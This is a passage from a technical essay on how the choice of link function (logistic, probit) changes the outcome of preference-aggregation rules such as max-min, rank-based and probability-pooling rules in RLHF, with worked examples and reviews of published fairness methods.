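where $P_i(a)$ is person $i$'s probability for $a$. If probabilities are proportional to $e^{s}$, as in the many-option version of the logistic model, raising them to the power $\alpha$ amounts to taking $e^{\alpha s}$. Pooling probabilities then matches the exponential rule for scores, provided that each person's values of $e^s$ have the same total. The match relies on the logistic form, and probit scores do not give it.

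People can also easily exaggerate the probabilities they report. In the paper's example, one person puts 60% on the first of two answers and everyone else puts 20% on it. A rule that takes the lowest probability anyone gives each answer, then rescales these to add up to 100%, gives the first answer 33%. That person can raise the result to 60% by reporting 87% instead.

A rule that uses no link function is still not neutral. Suppose one person chooses X over the reference 99% of the time and another does so 60% of the time, while both choose Y over it 78% of the time. The logistic totals are 5.00 for X and 2.53 for Y, and the probit totals are 2.58 and 1.54, so X wins by a wide margin under both links. Adding log probabilities instead ranks the options by the product of their probabilities, which is 0.594 for X and 0.608 for Y, so Y wins. Someone who adopts this rule needs a reason to care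 about unanimous approval, beyond wanting to avoid choosing a link.

### Reliable preferences and important ones

A probability $p$ shows how reliably people prefer one option to another, which may have little to do with how much the difference matters to them. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two improvements to a chatbot's answers. One corrects an obvious spelling mistake, and the other replaces dangerously wrong medical advice with accurate information. Nearly everyone would choose the improved version in both cases. If the shares are equal, any function of $p$, including the logistic score, the probit score and the log probability, gives both improvements the same value.

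A very bad reference can also hide differences that people care about a great deal. If people choose every serious option over the reference more than 99% of the time, the log probabilities differ by at most about 0.01 per person. Wang and colleagues recommend a reference that is good but achievable, and within the range where the reward model's predictions are meaningful. The transform is then informative near the reference, but whoever picks the reference also decides which differences count.

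Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. This took the labellers about 6–10% longer than choosing between the answers. After rescaling, the amounts were more sharply peaked than a logistic distribution, with tails that fell off faster, which they take as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model.

Thin tails in the payments are weak evidence about the link and don't show that the noise is normal. The logistic assumption concerns the noise in repeated judgements of the same pair, but the payments come from thousands of different pairs, and the model allows their true differences to have any distribution.

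Their other test bears more directly on importance. A model trained on the payments predicted new payments with a mean squared error 56% lower than that of a model trained on choices alone. The comparison somewhat favours the first model, since it was trained in the units it had to predict, but it suggests that the payments contain information missing from the choices.

Using payments requires further assumptions. The labellers never paid the amounts they named, and the method treats five dollars as worth exactly five times one dollar. Whitfill and Slocum then divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation. This removes differences in how freely people name large sums, but also any real differences in how much they care about the answers.

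## When the max-min rule depends on the link

If every group compares each outcome directly with the same reference option, any increasing link gives the same max-min result. This holds even though the rule depends only on the lowest score and the links differ most at extreme scores. The choice of link can change the result when analysts build scores from chains of comparisons, average them, rescale them separately for each group or correct them for noise. Published methods for training chatbots on the max-min rule usually do at least one of these.

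### Why direct comparisons make the rule immune

Let $p_k(x)$ be the share of comparisons in which group $k$ chooses outcome $x$ over the reference. Its score under the link $F$ is $F^{-1}(p_k(x))$. Since $F^{-1}$ is increasing, the group with the lowest share also has the lowest score:

$$\min_k F^{-1}\big(p_k(x)\big) = F^{-1}\Big(\min_k p_k(x)\Big).$$

The winner is therefore the outcome whose lowest share is highest, whatever $F$ is. In the previous section, sums of logistic and probit scores gave opposite rankings of a balanced policy (90% and 90%) and a lopsided one (45% and 99.2%). Under the max-min rule, the balanced policy wins for every link because its lowest share is 90%, compared with 45% for the lopsided policy.

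The same proof covers any rule that depends only on the score at one fixed position, such as the median group's score. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a converse result. If a rule satisfies some standard axioms, treats everyone alike and gives the same ranking after any increasing change applied to everyone's scores, then it must depend only on the score at one fixed position. If we also require that a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one never makes things worse, only the max-min rule is left.

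The max-min rule is independent of the link only if the groups share one. With the recentred Gumbel curve, an 88% share gives a score of 1.69 if the data file lists the favourite first, while a 90% share gives only 1.20 if it lists the favourite second. Priors can also make the result depend on the link. With a standard normal prior, a group with ten straight wins scores 1.63 under the logistic link and 1.47 under the probit. A group with a 90% share in a very large sample scores 2.20 under the logistic link and 1.28 under the probit, so the first group is worse off under the logistic link and the second is worse off under the probit.

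The reference also has to be equally good for every group, and no link can guarantee that. Adding a constant to one group's scores raises every outcome's sum by the same amount, so the outcome with the highest sum stays the same, but the group with the lowest score can easily change.

### Chains of comparisons

Suppose group 1 prefers its outcome under the current policy to an intermediate option 90% of the time, and prefers the intermediate option to the baseline 90% of the time. In a direct comparison, group 2 prefers its outcome to the baseline 99% of the time.

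| Link | Group 1 | Group 2 | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 4.39 | 4.60 | Group 1 |
| Probit | 2.56 | 2.33 | Group 2 |

Suppose the budget allows a large improvement for only one group. Policy X helps group 1 and leaves group 2 with the lowest score, while policy Y does the reverse. Under the logistic link, the lowest score is 4.60 with X and 4.39 with Y, so the max-min rule selects X. Under the probit link, the lowest score is 2.33 with X and 2.56 with Y, so the rule selects Y.

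Asking group 1 to compare its outcome directly with the baseline would show whether it is worse off, without assuming a link function. Group 1 is worse off if fewer than 99% of its members prefer their outcome to the baseline. The logistic link predicts 98.8% and the probit link 99.5%, so the survey would need to be large to distinguish between them.

Chains of moderate preferences rarely make the max-min rule depend on the link. In an example from *Preference learning made easy* (2025), chained preferences of 60% and 70% imply a preference of 77.8% under the logistic link. The probit link gives 78.2%. The two links can disagree about which group is worst off only if the other group's share falls between these figures, in which case the two groups' shares are almost equal.

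### Averages over prompts and answers

A chatbot answers many prompts, so training methods usually average each group's scores across prompts before finding the lowest average. Suppose group 1 prefers the chatbot's answer to a reference answer 60% of the time on nine prompts out of ten, and 99.9% of the time on the tenth. Group 2 prefers it 72% of the time on every prompt.

| What is averaged | Group 1 | Group 2 | Worst-off group |
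|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic scores | 1.06 | 0.94 | Group 2 |
| Probit scores | 0.54 | 0.58 | Group 1 |
| Shares | 64% | 72% | Group 1 |

The near-unanimous prompt raises group 1 above group 2 under the logistic link but not under the probit link. The two links rank the groups differently whenever group 2's share is between about 70.5% and 74.1%. Averaging the shares avoids both links but has the same effect as using a linear link. Using the median prompt would not depend on the link, but it would ignore the tenth prompt completely.

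Another option is to find the lowest score on each prompt separately. The choice of link then doesn't affect the result if developers can choose the answer to each prompt independently. But a real chatbot has one set of parameters and a limit on how far training may change it, so improving the answer to one prompt can worsen the answer to another, and the sizes of the scores matter again.

Even a single prompt involves an average, because a chatbot chooses its answers at random. *The Sign Estimator* notes that, with a penalty for drift, the sizes of the scores affect the probability of each answer. The immunity therefore applies when choosing among fixed answers, but not when choosing how likely each answer should be.

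Another problem is that no link makes averages over prompts comparable between groups with separate reward models. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) points out that Bradley–Terry training leaves a separate constant undetermined for each prompt. The average of these constants can therefore differ between groups, and an accidental difference of 0.2 would be enough to reverse the logistic result in the table above. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) likewise warns against comparing average score margins across reward models.

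Standardizing the rewards of several answers to the same prompt removes the constant, but it also sets every group's average for that prompt to zero. Measuring each reward relative to the same reference answer also removes the constant, but still allows comparisons between groups.

### Scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1

Analysts who distrust comparisons between groups often give each group's worst option a score of 0 and its best option a score of 1. This removes differences in zero point and unit between the groups' scales, but it makes the result depend on the link function.

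Suppose two groups choose among three options, P, Q and X. Group 1 likes P best and Q least, and chooses P over Q 99% of the time. Group 2 likes Q best and P least, and chooses Q over P 68.6% of the time. X is a compromise that group 1 chooses over Q 90% of the time and group 2 chooses over P 60% of the time.

| Link | X for group 1 | X for group 2 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.478 | 0.519 | 0.478 |
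| Probit | 0.551 | 0.523 | 0.523 |

The worst-off group changes with the link, and the decision can change too. Tossing a coin between P and Q gives each group an average of exactly 0.5 under every link. The max-min rule therefore prefers the coin toss under the logistic link and the compromise under the probit link.

The link matters here because the rescaling divides each group's scores by the gap between its best and worst options. Group 1's gap comes from a 99% preference, which the logistic link stretches much more than it does a 90% preference.

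Rescaling also lets irrelevant options affect the result. Hall and colleagues, who work with costs, give an example in which two people's costs are added and the lower total is better. Option $x$ has costs of 2 and 4, $y$ has 4 and 2, and $z$ has 3 and 3. After each person's costs are divided by their range, $x$ and $y$ tie. If the costs of $z$ change to 1 and 8, $x$ beats $y$ by 1.33 to 1.67, although the original costs of $x$ and $y$ are the same as before.

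### Groups with different amounts of noise

Noise pulls a group's scores towards zero, so if two groups like an outcome equally, the noisier one looks worse off. The error reverses for outcomes they dislike. If both groups place an outcome 2 logits below the reference and group 2's choices are twice as noisy, group 1 chooses it over the reference 12% of the time and group 2 27%, so group 1 looks worse off. In each case, every shared link identifies the same group as worse off, although the two groups are equally well off.

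The immunity proof assumes that both groups have the same link, but here the link is $F(d)$ for group 1 and $F(d/2)$ for group 2. Doubling group 2's scores corrects for this but makes the max-min rule depend on $F$ again. Suppose group 1 chooses an outcome 99% of the time and group 2 chooses it 90% of the time. Under the logistic link, group 1's score is 4.60 and group 2's corrected score is 4.39, so group 2 is worse off. Under the probit link, the scores are 2.33 and 2.56, so group 1 is worse off.

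In practice, the analyst also has to estimate how much noisier group 2 is, and the estimate depends on the link too. If the difference between two options matters equally to both groups, and group 1 prefers the better one 99% of the time and group 2 90% of the time, then group 2 is 2.09 times as noisy as group 1 under the logistic link and 1.82 times under the probit link.

### Max-min methods for training chatbots

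*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), the best-known method, fits a separate logistic reward model to each group. If group membership is unknown, it assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits the models and repeats. At each training step, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the chatbot to suit that group. If a different link changes which group has the lowest average, it therefore also changes the direction of training.

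Chakraborty and colleagues developed their method because a single reward model neglects minorities. With two simulated groups of equal size, a single model predicted one group's choices with 67% accuracy and the other's with 70%. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, the accuracies were 72% for the first and 42% for the second. They then used their method to train the language model Tulu2-7B. Its answers beat the original model's 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60.0% by the second's. For a chatbot trained on the single reward model from the ten-to-one data, the win rates were 55.1% and 45.1%. GPT-4 simulated the annotators and judged the answers, and the test had only 50 prompts, so small differences mean little.

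These win rates come from comparing each chatbot directly with the original Tulu2-7B. Comparing the chatbots by their lowest win rate therefore does not depend on the choice of link, although their training does.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) keeps the same objective but lets the groups' reward models share a layer, so the majority's data help estimate the minority's scores. In a test on film reviews with a 1% minority, this raised the minority's average score from 0.590 to 0.687, compared with 0.808 for training on the true rewards. On school mathematics problems, sharing a layer helped when the minority was 10% of the population or less, but separate models did better at 15% and 20%. With very small minorities, errors in estimating the scores are probably a bigger problem than the choice of link.

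Mukherjee and colleagues also state that the group with the lowest reward is the one whose preferred distribution of answers has the highest entropy (is the most spread out). This can't hold for arbitrary rewards, because adding a constant to one group's rewards changes its average reward but not its preferred distribution. Selecting a group by entropy would also tend to pick out noisy groups, since noise compresses a group's scores and spreads out its distribution. Their estimate of how much data the max-min objective needs relies on the claim about entropy.

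*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) looks for the group with the highest average DPO loss instead of the group with the lowest reward. Groups that accumulate more loss get more weight in later updates. In experiments on survey data from different countries, this improved results for the worst-performing groups and reduced the differences between groups.

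The link affects average losses too. Suppose the model gives both options equal scores in every group 2 comparison, so that group's average loss is 0.69 under either link. For group 1, the model scores the preferred option much higher in 95% of comparisons, but scores the losing option 10 logits higher in the other 5%. Group 1's average loss is then about 0.5 under the logistic link and 1.0 under the probit link (with the usual factor of 1.702), so group 2 is worst off under the logistic link and group 1 under the probit link. Ramesh and colleagues note that a hinge or squared loss can replace the logistic loss, which could also change which group is worst off.

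Noise raises a group's loss even when the model is perfect. If a group's preferences are all 60–40, its loss cannot fall below 0.67. Suppose another group's preferences are all 95–5 but the model predicts 60–40. Its loss is 0.53, so training would concentrate on the first group, where nothing can improve. Measuring regret, the difference between a group's loss and the lowest loss possible for that group, solves this. The first group's regret is 0 and the second's is 0.33.

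*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) uses regret in this way for groups whose data differ in noise, and estimates each group's lowest possible loss from the data. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) also supports using regret, in a problem outside preference learning: summarizing data from several sources in a few dimensions. When some sources were noisier than others, minimizing the worst regret approximately recovered the solution for noise-free data. Minimizing the worst error did not recover it and led to larger worst-case errors.

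Regret measured in scores is less helpful because it depends on the link even with direct comparisons. For example, one group's best outcome might raise its share from 90% to 99%, and another's from 50% to 90%. The first group then has the larger regret under the logistic link, but the second does under the probit link.

*MPO* (2025) treats the minimum in the max-min rule as a weighted sum whose weights are chosen to make the sum as low as possible. *Projection Optimization* (2025) obtains max-min training as the extreme case of a family of averages. The choice made by less extreme members of such families can depend on the link. In the earlier example, the exponential rule chose B under the logistic link and A under the probit link. The max-min rule chooses B under both, because B's lowest share is 2.5% and A's is 1%.

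*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) uses a softened rule of this kind that gives more weight to groups with poor results so far. It improved the worst-off group's result by up to 28% compared with averaging the groups' rewards, and its overall results were better than the minimum rule's in most of the settings tested. The rewards need no pairwise link because they measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the model's answers to survey questions match a group's predicted answers. But developers can measure closeness in several ways, and their choice can change which group is worst off, much as the choice of link can.

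| Method | Worst case taken over | Sources of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Groups' average logistic rewards | Chains, averages, noise |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Groups' average logistic rewards | Chains, averages, noise |
| Zhong and colleagues, max-min version | Parties' expected logistic rewards | Chains, averages, noise |
| Ramesh and colleagues | Groups' average DPO losses | Averages, noise |
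| Srewa and colleagues, minimum rule | Groups' similarity rewards | Measure of similarity |

### Working with win probabilities

Another approach leaves out the scores. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes a method that can take the worst case over groups' preference probabilities. Nash learning from human feedback, which *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) reviews, looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. It needs no link, but it pools everyone's choices, so a policy unbeaten overall may still lose badly among a minority of people.

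*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends this idea to groups. Its method can give different answers to members of different groups, and it ensures that no group's members, on average, much prefer any fixed mix of answers to the ones they get. This holds for all groups at once, including overlapping ones, and for any pattern of choices. The possible error shrinks with the square root of the number of people sampled from the group, so small groups get weaker guarantees.

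A link comes back in when Brodkey and colleagues turn win probabilities into welfare. They assume that every person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone chooses according to the logistic link with the same noise. With enough data, each group then gets at least a fraction

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{e^\beta - 1}{e^\beta + 1}$$

of the welfare that its best fixed mix would provide, where $\beta$ is the largest possible score difference. If the strongest possible preference is 73%, the guarantee is 92%. If it is 99.3%, the guarantee falls to 39%. The proof uses only the link's symmetry and its concavity above zero, so we can repeat it for the probit link, which gives 94% and 50%.

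Actual results can be much better than the guarantee. Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then trained on those comparisons. For the worst-off group, the best fixed mix provided on average 1.08 times as much welfare as their policy and 1.28 times as much as Nash learning.

### Ranks and quantiles

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, replace each person's score for a policy with its rank, the fraction of all possible policies that the person likes no better than that one. Their max-quantile rule picks the policy whose lowest rank across people is highest. They prove that some policy always has a rank of at least $1/e$ (about 37%) for every person. They also define a version of the Borda count, which adds up each policy's ranks.

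Multiplying one person's rewards by a constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves that person's ranks unchanged. Ranks therefore remove the arbitrary zeros and the differences in noise that trouble the ordinary max-min rule. In a simulation, Alamdari and colleagues had five people with different priorities share one inspector for five warehouses, and gave their rewards deliberately different scales. They measured inequality with the Gini index, where 0 means complete equality:

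| Rule | Gini index |
|---|---|
| Sum | 0.439 |
| Max-min | 0.286 |
| Borda count | 0.023 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 |

The comparison somewhat favours the rank-based rules, because the index rescales each person's returns to run from 0 to 1, while the sum and the max-min rule used the original scales.

Using ranks does not remove the dependence on the link if the policies involve chance. Alamdari and colleagues rank policies by expected reward, an average of scores. In the example with the compromise X, group 1 ranks the coin toss (0.5) above X under the logistic link, where X scores 0.478, and below X under the probit link, where X scores 0.551. Ranks do not depend on the link only when people rank fixed options and each option is compared directly with the same reference.

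Ranks also discard information about strength. If one group chooses P over Q 99% of the time and another chooses Q over P 51% of the time, the groups rank the two options in opposite order and the Borda count is tied. Ranks depend on which options are included, too. Adding several options that only one group dislikes raises that group's rank for everything else, so the group looks better off even though nothing it cares about has improved.

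Computing the ranks is another obstacle. Alamdari and colleagues estimated them from 500,000 random policies for a problem with 243 states and six actions. A chatbot has far more possible answers, so a practical version would have to rank a limited set of candidate answers or policies, and the choice of candidates would affect which group counts as worst off.
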